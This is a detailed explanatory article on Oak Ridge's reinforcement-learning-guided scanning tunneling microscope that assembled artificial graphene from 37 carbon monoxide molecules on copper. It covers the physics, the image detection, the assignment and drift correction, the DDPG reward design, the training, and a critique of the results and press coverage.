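# The Oak Ridge AI system that builds artificial graphene molecule by molecule

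## What Oak Ridge announced, and how a microscope tip moves molecules

In early September 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a United States Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, announced that an AI-guided microscope had arranged 37 molecules of carbon monoxide (CO) on a copper crystal, one at a time. The pattern makes electrons at the copper's surface behave in some ways like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The instrument was a scanning tunneling microscope (STM), which images a surface with a very sharp metal tip and can also move single atoms and molecules with it. A trained program chose how close the tip came to each molecule and how fast it pulled. The work took about 900 moves over 25 hours, according to the laboratory's account, which AZoNano published on 3 September as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

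Physicists call such a pattern an artificial lattice, a repeating arrangement of placed atoms or molecules that gives surface electrons properties the bare surface lacks. A lattice that confines the electrons to a honeycomb, as carbon atoms do in graphene, is artificial graphene. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, the paper behind the announcement, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) placed the molecules on a triangular lattice. The electrons go to the centres of the triangles, which form the honeycomb. AZoNano and *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) both wrongly describe the molecules themselves as forming the honeycomb.

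The paper has seven authors, all at Oak Ridge's Center for Nanophase Materials Sciences. Ganesh Narasimha wrote the code for the training and the automated experiment, Mykola Telychko prepared the experimental setup, and the two ran the molecule-moving experiments. Wooin Yang measured the electronic spectra and helped design the software that finds molecules in the images. Arthur Baddorf, An-Ping Li and Rama Vasudevan conceived and supervised the project, and P. Ganesh contributed to the original idea.

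### An experiment older than its news

The group had been building lattices from CO on copper for some time before it used a machine-learning program to do the work. In a March 2024 conference talk, *Topological States in Artificial Lattices of Graphene by STM*, Baddorf, Yang and colleagues described islands of CO in modified honeycomb patterns, and narrow strips that acted as graphene-like wires. They mentioned machine learning once in their abstract, as an aid in building junctions between wires of different widths.

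A year later, at the American Physical Society's March 2025 meeting, Narasimha presented the learning system. *Artificial structures using reinforcement learning based matter manipulation*, the abstract by Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, describes every main part of the method but does not mention the 37-molecule lattice. The lattice and its spectra appeared in the August 2025 preprint.

The paper appears in the 2026 volume of *ACS Nano*, but it was probably published online earlier. *Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares two authors with the paper, reproduces the paper's figures with a 2025 copyright line. By March 2026 the group had reported a second kind of lattice, the kagome pattern, which is a net of triangles that share corners, in another talk, *On-Surface Atom Manipulation for Simulating Quantum Many-Body States*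 (Yang, Narasimha and colleagues).

The laboratory announced the work in September 2026, and press coverage followed, including Adrien's article of 21 September. The experiment is therefore at least a year older than the news about it, and the method is about eighteen months older. The experiment is best read as a record of what a small learning program could do with a microscope in 2025.

The process is semi-automated, although Oak Ridge's announcement opens by describing the AI as "working more than 25 hours straight without a human operator". Further down, the announcement also calls the process semi-automated, because an operator must still occasionally repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues use the same term, and they report that an operator intervened during this lattice's construction.

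Adrien describes a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance, which is fair if it means that the researchers chose them. They picked a pattern that Gomes, Manoharan and colleagues had used in 2012 to make artificial graphene from CO on copper, and gave the software the positions to fill. Narasimha and colleagues list inverse design, or computing a structure that would have a desired property, as a next step.

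### Imaging with a current, moving with a tip

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first STM at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. It works with an electric current that crosses empty space. The tip hovers a few atomic diameters above a conducting surface, and the instrument applies a small voltage, the bias, between the two. In classical physics no electron would have the energy to leave the metal and cross the gap. In quantum mechanics an electron is also a wave, which reaches a little way beyond the surface, so that a few electrons do get across. This is tunneling. At small bias the current *I* follows roughly

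*I* ∝ *V* · e^(−2κ*d*)

where *V* is the bias, *d* is the width of the gap, and κ is a constant of about 10 to 12 per nanometre for most metals. The exponential is what makes the instrument so sensitive. Lutz and Gross (2020), in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*, a short history by two IBM researchers, put the effect at a factor of 100: bring the tip one atomic diameter closer and the current rises a hundredfold.

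To make an image, actuators sweep the tip across the surface in rows while a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current at a fixed value, the setpoint. The recorded heights form the image. The tip touches nothing during imaging. Popular accounts often say it "feels" an atom, as AZoNano and Wisconsin MRSEC's university explainer *Scanning Tunneling Microscope* do, meaning that the current rises. The same instrument can also hold the tip over one spot and measure how the current changes with voltage. The Oak Ridge team used this method to look for the Dirac point, an energy at which a honeycomb lattice has few electron states.

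Because the current falls steeply with distance, most of it flows through whichever atom sticks out furthest from the tip. The arrangement of the last few atoms, called the tip apex, therefore determines how well the instrument images and how it pulls on a molecule. If one of those atoms shifts, both can change.

Moving atoms on purpose took most of another decade. Don Eigler of IBM built an STM that ran at 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, and limited uncontrolled motion between tip and sample to 2 picometres, about a hundredth of an atomic diameter. In 1990 Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported the first deliberate positioning of single atoms. Lutz and Gross recount that the pair spent 22 continuous hours at a computer keyboard, pulling 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM" in letters 5 nanometres tall.

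The Oak Ridge system placed about the same number of molecules in slightly more time. Xenon is easier to move because it clings weakly to a surface, but the comparison suggests that automation has so far saved the operator's attention more than time. That is still useful, because even fairly small structures take hundreds or thousands of separate manipulations, as Ramsauer, Simpson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning*. Oak Ridge was not the first to automate this kind of work. NIST, the US standards institute, had already reported assembling cobalt atoms on copper without human intervention.

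### The three settings

To move a molecule, the tip has to pull it sideways harder than the surface holds it in place, but the molecule must stay on the surface and not drift on its own. In the Oak Ridge procedure, the program positions the tip over a CO molecule, lowers the tip until it is very close, and moves it in a line to the target, pulling the molecule along. A new image then shows where the molecule ended up. Each cycle of imaging, moving and checking is called an iteration.

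Three settings govern the move, and Narasimha and colleagues gave the program a range for each:

| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bias voltage | 10 to 100 millivolts | With the setpoint, the height of the tip |
| Current setpoint | 10 to 90 nanoamperes | With the bias, the height of the tip |
| Speed | 0.5 to 5 nanometres per second | How fast the tip travels to the target |

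Typical imaging currents are below one nanoampere, so all of these setpoints bring the tip unusually close. The first two settings jointly determine the tip's height through the ratio of current to voltage, which is the conductance of the gap. Raising the current setpoint at the same bias lowers the tip. Lowering the bias at the same current also lowers it, because the feedback circuit has to narrow the gap to maintain the current.

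At the gentlest settings, 10 nanoamperes at 100 millivolts, the conductance is one-ninetieth of that at the other extreme, 90 nanoamperes at 10 millivolts. By Lutz and Gross's rule that conductance changes a hundredfold per atomic diameter, the whole range of settings changes the tip's height by about one atom. This is a rough estimate, because the formula above is less exact when the tip and molecule are nearly in contact. From experience, the team favoured settings that bring the tip close to the molecule, and for part of the training data they used only 10 to 30 millivolts and 70 to 90 nanoamperes.

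A poor choice can leave the molecule where it was, which wastes one iteration. Worse, it can change the tip apex and make the tip useless for further work. The operator then has to stop and restore the tip, for instance by applying a high voltage or by making it pick up an atom or molecule from the surface. Narasimha and colleagues say that this process, called tip conditioning, is time-consuming. They also say that researchers have explored so few artificial structures because the tip is sensitive and the moves are slow.

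Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022), in *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, explain that experimenters must find the right settings afresh for every combination of atom, surface and tip apex. The apex can also change in the middle of a job, so settings that worked earlier may fail. A program that learns from its results could help with this problem.

### Why carbon monoxide on copper

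The surface is Cu(111), a copper crystal cut so that its surface atoms form a triangular pattern. Neighbouring atoms are about 0.254 nanometres apart, a distance physicists write as *a*. The team cleaned the crystal by repeatedly bombarding it with neon ions and heating it, then cooled it to about 12 kelvin and let in a trace of CO gas for ten seconds. The CO molecules landed at random. All the later work took place in ultrahigh vacuum, which keeps other molecules off the surface, and at 9.7 kelvin, which is cold enough for the CO to stay where the tip leaves it.

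The first advantage of this pairing is that CO tends to sit directly on top of a copper atom. The crystal therefore provides a grid of positions, and a builder can write any design as a list of grid points. In the 37-molecule lattice, neighbouring molecules are 6*a* apart, or about 1.5 nanometres. The drawback is that a molecule that misses its place settles on another copper atom, at least one full *a* away.

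The second attraction is that Cu(111) has a surface state, a set of electrons that move almost freely along the surface in two dimensions. According to Narasimha and colleagues, a CO molecule ties up the surface electrons at its own site and the nearest neighbouring sites, so the electron waves around it interfere and form standing patterns. A regular array of CO molecules leaves the electrons a regular set of places to occupy, which imposes a new lattice on them. Other groups have used CO on Cu(111) to make electron patterns that resemble fractals and quasicrystals, which are ordered but never repeat.

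The spacing of an artificial lattice is also several times that of the atoms in a natural crystal. Baddorf and colleagues note that larger spacings make a lattice easier to characterise and give the builder more control over its geometry. An experimenter can place the tip over a chosen point in the pattern and measure there, or remove a single molecule and see what changes.

At a spacing of 6*a*, 37 molecules cover roughly 75 square nanometres, a patch less than ten nanometres across if it is compact. The pattern depends on the copper beneath it and on the low temperature. The team made something closer to a working model of a material than to the materials for high-speed electronics and memory devices that AZoNano mentions. Physicists can rearrange and measure it, but they cannot take it out of the vacuum chamber.

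### Learning by reward

The program that picks the three settings learned to do so by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains software by rewarding actions that lead towards a goal. At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives a description of its environment, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that grades the outcome. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a series of steps. At Oak Ridge, the environment is the microscope and the copper surface with its molecules. The state consists of the molecule's current position, its target and the angle of the intended move, and the action is a choice of bias, setpoint and speed. The reward grows as the molecule gets nearer to its target and jumps when it arrives.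 An episode is a series of iterations with one molecule, and it ends when the molecule reaches its target or after ten iterations.

RL suits the task of moving CO because the agent can keep adjusting its policy during construction, as results come in from a tip that keeps changing. Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues recommend RL for microscopy because it copes with rare rewards and can learn long sequences of actions, but those strengths matter little here, where every iteration earns a score and no episode runs beyond ten iterations. The agent supplies only three numbers for each move, while separate software finds the molecules, assigns each to a target and plans the route.

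## How the software finds, assigns and steers the molecules

Each iteration begins when Python code sends commands over a network connection to the microscope's control software, which scans the area and returns an image. An image-recognition model finds the molecules in the image, and a matching routine assigns each one a target. Path rules then determine where the tip should go, and the learning agent supplies its three settings. After the move, the microscope scans the area again and the program scores the result. If the molecule has not reached its target, the next iteration uses this second image as its first.

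AZoNano calls the AI the system's "eyes" and "brain", meaning the image model and the learning agent. Both learned from data. The rest of the software is conventional code that the programmers wrote or took from standard libraries.

| Step | What does the work | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | The microscope's own control software | No |
| Detect | An image model | Yes |
| Assign | A standard matching routine | No |
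| Move | Path rules for the tip's route; the agent for bias, setpoint and speed | Only the three settings |
| Rescan | The control software, with a correction for drift | No, apart from detecting the molecules again |
| Score | A fixed formula | No |

The learning agent therefore had a narrower job than the one in *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, which moved silver atoms on a silver surface. That agent chose six numbers for each move: the bias, the conductance, and two coordinates each for the tip's start and end points. At Oak Ridge, hand-written code set the start and end points. This leaves the agent less to learn, but it also makes the success of a move depend partly on rules the agent cannot change.

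### Finding the molecules

The image model belongs to a family called YOLO, for "You Only Look Once". These neural networks process a picture in a single pass and return a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each box should contain one CO molecule. To train the model, Narasimha and colleagues marked the molecules in about 100 images and then produced more examples by transforming those images. This is a small training set, but the model has only one kind of object to find.

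The team set the confidence threshold for accepting boxes at 0.2 so that the model would still find molecules when the image was poor. The low threshold raises the risk of false detections, which can cause problems later in the iteration because the matching, the path rules and the drift correction all start from the detected positions.

Touching molecules are harder to detect than separate ones. Two CO molecules that sit 2*a* apart, or about 0.5 nanometres, appear in the image as overlapping shapes, and the model has to return two overlapping boxes. But detectors also often produce overlapping boxes for a single object, so the software needs a rule for telling one molecule from two. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most detectors discard the box with the lower confidence score if this ratio is above a threshold.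 The software counts two neighbours as one molecule if the threshold is too low, and may count one molecule twice if it is too high.

The Oak Ridge team set the threshold at 0.5. The ratio for two equal square boxes side by side falls below 0.5 when their centres are more than a third of a box width apart.

The team also tried two versions of the model. The older yolov8s was reliable for single molecules, but the newer yolov10s was better at separating joined ones, so the team used yolov10s to build the lattices. Narasimha and colleagues show examples of its detections but give no error rate, which makes it hard to tell how many failed iterations began with a misread image and how many with a poor choice of settings.

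### Matching molecules to targets

Next, the program has to settle which molecule goes to which target. An obvious method is to take the nearest pair first, then the nearest pair among those left, and so on. This can be wasteful. Suppose that two molecules lie on a line at positions 0 and 5, and that the targets are at 3 and 8. The distances are:

| | Target at 3 | Target at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule at 0 | 3 | 8 |
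| Molecule at 5 | 2 | 3 |

The nearest pair is the molecule at 5 and the target at 3, which are 2 apart. Matching them leaves the molecule at 0 to travel to 8, for a total of 10. If the molecule from 5 moves first, it also blocks the other's path at 3. The best matching sends the molecule at 0 to 3 and the molecule at 5 to 8. Each travels 3, for a total of 6, and neither blocks the other.

Mathematicians call this the linear assignment problem. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance from molecule *i* to target *j*, the task is to give every molecule *i* its own target σ(*i*) so that the sum

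*d*(1, σ(1)) + *d*(2, σ(2)) + … + *d*(*n*, σ(*n*))

is as small as possible. With 37 molecules and 37 targets there are more than 10⁴³ possible matchings, far too many to check one by one. Fortunately, exact methods can find the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of *n*, which is almost no work for a computer at this size. The Oak Ridge code calls a ready-made routine from SciPy, a free library of scientific software. Chen and colleagues had used the same SciPy function, also with distance as the cost.

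Minimising the total distance also keeps straight paths on a flat surface from crossing, because swapping the targets of two crossing paths would always shorten the total. A path can still pass too close to another molecule, and the tip may then disturb that molecule or join it to the one being moved. Narasimha and colleagues wrote a second cost function that penalises possible collisions, but found that distance alone worked for simple structures.

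Other groups have dealt with collisions more directly. Chen and colleagues added a search method called a rapidly-exploring random tree. It grows a branching set of trial paths from the starting point, rejects branches that would hit another atom, and stops when a branch reaches the target. The path it finds may be longer than necessary.

A 2026 conference paper, *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving*, instead describes a method that plans the order of the moves. After the assignment, a constraint solver looks for a schedule that gives each molecule a clear path when it moves. The method assembled structures of up to 420 molecules, though only in simulation. Such an ordering step would become more useful at Oak Ridge as the patterns became larger and denser.

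The Oak Ridge team first found that, with more than about ten molecules, the matching of molecules to targets changed from one iteration to the next, so the routine could reassign a molecule that was already partway to its target.

This can easily happen with just two molecules. Suppose they sit at 0 and 1 on a line, with targets at 5 and 6. Sending them to 5 and 6 in order gives a total distance of 5 + 5 = 10, and swapping the targets gives 6 + 4 = 10. Because the totals are equal, a slight shift off the line in one detected position is enough to determine which matching the software chooses. Near-ties are likely to be more common with more molecules, and the detected positions change slightly with each new image.

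The team solved this by computing the full matching once and keeping it fixed. In every later iteration, the molecules that are not being moved keep their targets, so the only target left for the moving molecule is its own. If a molecule lands somewhere unexpected, the fixed matching may no longer be the shortest possible, but a slightly longer plan is a smaller problem than changing targets halfway through a move. A fixed target also keeps the scores meaningful, since the program grades each move by the distance left to that target.

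### Freeing a molecule that sticks

Normally, the tip travels in a straight line from the molecule to its target. During the experiments, some molecules stopped responding because they stayed fixed at a copper site or had joined other CO molecules. If a molecule's position does not change across iterations, the code classes it as stuck and works through a set sequence of remedies.

It begins by having the tip pull the molecule towards the target but continue a little way past it. The extra distance grows in steps of one-tenth of the molecule's width, which the code takes from the detection box. Narasimha and colleagues found this particularly suited to moves of less than 1 nanometre and to separating joined molecules. A likely explanation is that a molecule stays on its copper atom until the tip is far enough ahead to pull it to the next one, and on a very short move the tip may stop before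 it gets that far.

Overshooting also helped with silver atoms. The hand-tuned settings that Chen and colleagues used for comparison took the tip 0.1 nanometres past the target every time. Their trained agent also learned to overshoot through trial and error, going further past the target on longer moves. The Oak Ridge programmers wrote the overshoot into their code themselves.

If the overshoot reaches its limit and the molecule still has not moved, the code changes the tip's direction. It calculates the angle from the molecule to the target and picks the closest of the copper surface's axes, which lie at multiples of 60 degrees. The tip then pulls the molecule along that axis in increments of one-tenth of the manipulation distance.

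CO prefers to sit on copper atoms, which form a straight row along each axis, so the molecule can move along a row from one preferred site to the next. Narasimha and colleagues describe these rows as low-energy pathways. Following an axis instead of a straight line to the target adds little distance, because the direction to the target is never more than 30 degrees from the nearest axis. At 30 degrees, a short step along the axis still brings the molecule closer to the target by about 87 percent of the step's length.

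After a set number of attempts along the chosen axis, the code switches to small random moves along the copper axes. None of these remedies involves learning. People chose the limits and step sizes, and the team adjusted some of them while building the large lattice.

Narasimha and colleagues present the use of the crystal axes as a departure from earlier work. It does differ from Chen and colleagues' method, in which the agent learned to move atoms in any direction and the targets were set without regard to the orientation of the silver lattice.

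### Using molecules to find the copper axes

To follow the axes, the code needs their directions. Chen and colleagues note that individual atoms on a tightly packed metal surface are difficult to resolve, so an ordinary image may not show these directions. The Oak Ridge team used the CO molecules as markers instead.

They pulled three molecules into a row, with each one 2*a* from the next. The geometry of the triangular grid explains why this reveals an axis. If one copper atom lies *m* steps from another along one axis and *n* steps along a second axis at 60 degrees to the first, the distance between them is

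*a* · √(*m*² + *mn* + *n*²)

Only six atoms are 2*a* from any given atom, and all six lie along an axis. The next nearer and farther atoms are about 1.73*a* and 2.65*a* away, or 0.44 and 0.67 nanometres, and lie off the axes. A row of molecules spaced 2*a* apart must therefore run along an axis.

The team then moved the middle molecule away, leaving the outer two 4*a* apart, and used the same approach to find a second axis. Once they had both axes, they rotated the scan frame, the rectangle that the microscope images, until one copper axis was horizontal. After that, the code could treat 0, 60 and 120 degrees as the directions of the copper rows.

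The alignment also determines whether the targets fall on copper atoms. If the design for the large lattice were slightly rotated, its outer targets would shift off the atoms beneath them. At three lattice spacings from the centre, or 18*a*, an error of only 1.6 degrees moves a target by half a copper spacing. The molecule could then settle on the wrong atom even if the tip moved exactly as instructed. An error in the length scale has a similar effect, and the team had to calibrate the scale separately.

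### Keeping track of a drifting surface

The Oak Ridge microscope scans again after every move. Chen and colleagues saved a little time by skipping the scan after about 10 percent of moves. Their system used a small neural network and a formula to estimate, from the electric current during the move, whether the atom had shifted. If it apparently had not, the microscope often skipped the scan.

Drift makes it harder to compare the images from before and after a move. Parts of a microscope expand and contract with changes in temperature, which gradually shifts the tip relative to the sample (Sullivan, Valdés and colleagues, 2025, *afspm*). A molecule can then appear to have moved when it has stayed on the same copper atom. Over many hours, the whole work area could also slide out of the image.

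The Oak Ridge program corrects for drift with an anchor molecule, whose position it treats as fixed. The anchor is either a spare molecule that the program doesn't move or the central molecule of the pattern. In each iteration, the program measures how far the anchor appears from its assigned position and shifts the scan frame to compensate. For example, if the anchor appears 0.1 nanometres too far to the right, the frame also moves 0.1 nanometres to the right. The program also removes the drift when it measures how far a molecule has to travel.

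The team's code contains two other methods, one that averages the apparent movement of all the stationary molecules and one that compares whole images. Narasimha and colleagues found the single anchor reliable, especially when the molecules were widely scattered, but that method depends on one detection. If the tip accidentally pushed the anchor to a neighbouring copper atom, the program would treat the shift as drift and move the frame by about a quarter of a nanometre.

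A change in the tip apex is a larger danger because it can drastically alter the images or fill them with noise, and the image model may then detect molecules in the wrong places. If the program used one of these wrong positions for the anchor, it would calculate a large false drift and could send the tip across the surface without control. To prevent this, the team had the program leave the tip and the scan frame where they are whenever the calculated drift exceeds 1.5 times the average. With an average drift of 0.1 nanometres, for example, the program would correct for a calculated drift of 0.14 nanometres but not for one of 2 nanometres.

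The limit protects the tip, but because it cannot distinguish a false detection from a genuine jump of the same size, it ignores both. Sullivan and colleagues' software instead matches many features between two scans, predicts the drift from its recent course, and triggers a new scan if the predicted and measured positions are too far apart. They ran it for about 16 hours on another kind of scanning microscope, under room conditions, over an area 2 micrometres across.

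Matching many features makes the result less dependent on any single one, but it needs a surface with enough distinctive detail, and a sparse scatter of identical molecules on smooth copper has little. The anchor is also better for long jobs, because the program always compares it with the same assigned position. In the software by Sullivan and colleagues, older reference images eventually drop out of a queue, so small errors can build up as newer images replace them.

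After correcting for drift, the program can measure how far the molecule is from its target and score the move. Without the correction, a drift of one copper spacing could make a failed move look successful, and the agent would learn from the wrong score.

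## Learned settings compared with random ones

The learning agent's only feedback is the score at the end of each iteration, so it learns about bias, setpoint and speed only from the settings it has tried and their scores.

### State, settings and reward

Before a move, the agent receives five numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These are the molecule's two coordinates, its target's two coordinates and the angle of the planned move.

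None of the five describes the tip, so two moves can look identical to the agent and still end differently because the apex changed in between. Narasimha and colleagues treat the task as a Markov decision process, the standard model in RL, in which the odds of each outcome depend only on the current state and the chosen action. This is only approximately true when the tip changes. A human operator who saw three pulls fail in a row would suspect the tip, but the agent's state holds no record of past failures. The agent can adapt to a new apex only by training on new results.

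The agent returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a bias, a setpoint and a speed within the permitted ranges. If the conversion is linear, three zeros give the midpoints of those ranges, which are 55 millivolts, 50 nanoamperes and 2.75 nanometres per second. When the agent proposed a value outside a range, the software used the nearest limit.

The reward depends on how far the molecule is from its target after the move:

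reward = 10 × (1 − *d*/*d*₀) if *d* ≥ ε

reward = 100 if *d* < ε

Here *d* is the remaining distance, *d*₀ is the distance at the start, and ε is the tolerance, the largest error that still counts as success. For a molecule that starts 5 nanometres from its target, with a tolerance of 0.3 nanometres, the formula gives:

| Distance after the move | Reward |
|---|---|
| 6 nanometres | −2 |
| 5 nanometres (no change) | 0 |
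| 3 nanometres | 4 |
| 1 nanometre | 8 |
| Less than 0.3 nanometres | 100 |

Because the formula divides by the starting distance, the same error brings a larger penalty on a short move. Pushing a molecule from 5 to 6 nanometres away scores −2, while pushing one from 1 to 2 nanometres away scores −10.

The reward for arriving is much higher than the rest because the agent is trained to maximize its total reward over an episode, and an episode ends when the molecule arrives. Narasimha and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.8, so each iteration of delay reduces a reward's value by 20 percent. Suppose *d*₀ stays fixed through an episode and the first move brings the molecule from 5 nanometres to 1 nanometre from the target. If the second move brings it to the target, the total is 8 + 0.8 × 100 = 88. If the molecule instead stays 1 nanometre away for all ten iterations, the agent earns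 8 each time, and the discounted total is about 36.

If the reward for arriving were only 10, the agent would instead do best by never finishing. It would earn 10 in total for delivering the molecule on the first move, but 36 for leaving it just short of the target.

A discount factor of 0.8 also makes the agent short-sighted, because a reward nine iterations away keeps only 13 percent of its value. *AI-driven single-molecule lithography towards programmable molecular radical lattices* (2026) describes an agent that removes hydrogen from single molecules with an STM. That agent used a discount factor of 0.99, at which the same reward would keep 91 percent of its value.

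According to AZoNano, the model learned settings that nudge molecules into place "without damaging the microscope tip". The reward formula has no penalty for tip damage, so the model could have learned to avoid it only indirectly, because a damaged tip moves molecules badly and lowers the remaining scores in that episode. Damage on the last move of an episode would not lower that episode's total. The settings most likely to move a molecule also bring the tip closest to it, so a reward based on distance alone does little to discourage settings that could damage the tip.

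### An actor and a critic

Many RL methods choose from a short list of actions, such as left or right. A bias or a speed can take any value in its range, so the Oak Ridge team needed a method for continuous actions. They chose deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which they say needs little computation and comparatively few examples. They warn that its success can depend heavily on the training settings.

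DDPG trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes the state and returns the three settings. It is deterministic, meaning it gives one answer for each state rather than a set of probabilities. The critic takes a state and a choice of settings and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. At Oak Ridge, each network had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 68,000 adjustable weights.

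The critic learns from recorded moves. For each one, the algorithm calculates the value that the critic should have given:

*y* = *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, μ(*s*′))

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s*′ is the state after it, μ(*s*′) is the actor's choice of settings in that state, and *Q* is the critic's estimate of the total reward from there on. If the molecule has arrived, no further rewards follow, so *y* is 100.

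The molecule that moved from 5 nanometres to 1 nanometre received a reward of 8. If the critic estimates that the new state is worth 90, then *y* = 8 + 0.8 × 90 = 80. If the critic had valued the original move at 60, the algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to bring that estimate closer to 80. The critic's loss is the average squared difference between its estimates and the calculated values of *y*.

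The actor learns from the critic. If the critic predicts a higher total reward at a slightly lower bias, the algorithm changes the actor's weights so that it returns a slightly lower bias in that state. The actor never uses the rewards directly, so the quality of its settings depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

The critic's estimates also appear in the formula for *y*, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. To limit this, DDPG calculates *y* with slowly changing copies of both networks. In the Oak Ridge settings, each update moved the copies 0.5 percent of the way towards the current networks.

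### Training on recorded moves

An agent can learn all this by trial and error on the microscope, but every trial requires a new scan. In *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, training took about 2,250 iterations. At about 100 seconds per iteration, the pace of Oak Ridge's 37-molecule run, that training would take more than 60 hours.

Narasimha and colleagues therefore began with offline training, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded moves. The networks can train on the same moves thousands of times without occupying the microscope, and the team can try different training settings on the same data. But the agent cannot try new moves during this stage. If the critic overestimates the value of settings that are rare in the data, the actor will shift towards them, and failed moves can correct the error only once the agent runs on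 the microscope.

To collect the data, the program placed a target at random in the scan area, assigned a molecule to it and drew the three settings at random from their full ranges. Few of these moves succeeded, which left little evidence for training the critic on what leads to success.

The team then added a second batch of moves from its preferred narrower ranges, 10 to 30 millivolts and 70 to 90 nanoamperes. If the draws from the full ranges were uniform, only about one in 18 would have fallen within both narrower ranges. Even the gentlest combination in the second batch, 70 nanoamperes at 30 millivolts, puts the tip closer than about 87 percent of draws from the full ranges.

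The researchers already knew that a close tip works and chose much of the training data accordingly, so the agent did not have to discover this unaided. They do not mention narrowing the range of speeds, so the agent had the least help with that setting. For future work, Narasimha and colleagues suggest using human expertise more directly, for instance by training agents on a few demonstrations.

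The researchers describe the resulting dataset as small but do not give the number of moves. They enlarged it by making copies with random noise added to the state, using a noise factor of 0.01 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the positions were scaled to an image 20 nanometres wide, for example, this would typically shift a molecule by 0.2 to 1 nanometre. This is reasonable because the copper surface repeats itself, so settings that work in one place should also work nearby.

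The researchers added much smaller noise to the settings, with a factor of 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1, or less than a twentieth of a millivolt for the bias. They also shuffled the order of the episodes. These steps can make the agent less sensitive to exact positions, but they add no evidence about untried settings.

Training was stable only when the networks changed very slowly. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was one millionth for the actor and five millionths for the critic. The hydrogen-removing agent's networks used a rate 300 times that of the Oak Ridge actor.

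The losses of both networks fell at first. The team tracked training in steps of 2,000 epochs (rounds of training on the data), and after 10,000 epochs the critic's loss began to rise. Narasimha and colleagues took this as a sign that the critic's estimates had become unreliable and the actor was adapting to errors. Further training might have fitted the agent to peculiarities of the recorded moves and made it worse on new ones, so they used the version from 10,000 epochs.

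Stopping there was a sensible precaution, but the loss only indirectly indicates how well the agent moves molecules. It measures how closely the critic's estimates agree with each other and with the recorded rewards. A critic can have a low loss and still be wrong about settings missing from the data, so only running the agent on the microscope could show how well it worked.

### Fine-tuning on a small build

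On the microscope, the trained actor replaced the random draws of settings. The program scored the result of each move, and the agent kept learning from these results as it built, which Narasimha and colleagues call fine-tuning. The settings varied around the best values, so the agent also got results from neighbouring settings.

The first reported structure is one unit cell, the smallest repeating piece, of an artificial graphene lattice with a spacing of 7*a*, or about 1.8 nanometres. The reward rose during the build, up to about 120 iterations. The average reward per episode also rose, and the episodes became shorter.

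Those two trends are largely the same finding, because an episode that ends sooner has fewer low scores to average with the 100 points for arriving. For example, nine scores of 5 followed by 100 average 14.5, whereas one score of 5 followed by 100 averages 52.5.

The agent mostly chose a low bias, a high setpoint and a low speed. The bias and setpoint match what the researchers expected from experience, and they also fall in the range where the researchers had collected extra data. The agreement shows that the training produced sensible settings, but not that the agent would have found them without the extra data. The agent chose higher speeds in a later build, after the team retrained it for a new tip. This suggests that the best speed depends on the tip, and that learning from new results may be most useful for choosing the speed.

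It is less clear how much the agent learned during the build. Narasimha and colleagues list the same learning rates for offline training and fine-tuning. If the agent made one update per move, 120 moves would add little more than 1 percent to the 10,000 or more updates it had already made. It may have made many updates after each move, but the paper does not give the number. The reward could also have risen because the tip changed or the later moves happened to be easier.

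The tolerance for this build was 0.3 nanometres, slightly more than the 0.254 nanometres between neighbouring copper atoms, so a molecule counted as correctly placed on its target or on any of the six atoms around it. The agent earned the full 100 points at any of these seven sites and had no incentive to prefer the target. In the worst case, two neighbouring molecules meant to be 7*a* apart could end up 5*a* or 9*a* apart and both count as successes. Narasimha and colleagues acknowledge that the setting allows an error of up to one copper spacing.

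The team also used the procedure to write "ORNL", the laboratory's initials, in CO molecules. AZoNano presents this as a demonstration of versatility, and it does show that the system can fill an irregular set of positions as well as a repeating pattern. However, the lettering mainly tested the matching routine and the path rules. The agent handles one molecule at a time and its state contains nothing about the overall design, so its task is much the same whether the molecule belongs to a letter or a lattice.

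### A hundred random moves, then the agent

Narasimha and colleagues compared the learned settings with random ones within a single build. For the first 100 iterations, the program drew the bias, setpoint and speed at random. The trained agent then chose the settings for the rest of the build.

The 100 random iterations made up ten episodes, each limited to ten iterations, so no molecule can have reached its target in fewer than ten attempts. After the agent took over, the episodes eventually became shorter, and the settings narrowed from a wide scatter to the values it had learned.

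This is evidence that the system worked better with the agent than with random settings. But it is the only controlled comparison the team reports, and it consists of one random phase and one agent phase. Narasimha and colleagues graph the results but give no success rate for either phase.

Random settings are easy to beat. An experienced operator would bring the tip close from the start, as the researchers did when they collected their second batch of data. If the random settings were drawn uniformly from their full ranges, only about 13 of the 100 moves would have brought the tip as close as even the gentlest settings in that batch did. A simple program that always used 20 millivolts, 80 nanoamperes and a low speed might have done much better than the random settings without learning anything.

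Even so, about 13 close approaches without one early arrival is a poor result if closeness matters most. The speed may have been wrong in many of those moves, or the tip may have been in poor condition during the random phase. If the tip was the problem, a change in it may explain part of the later improvement.

This is hard to rule out because one method was always used before the other, so any change over time looks like a difference between the methods. Molecules moved later may also have had shorter or clearer paths than those moved first.

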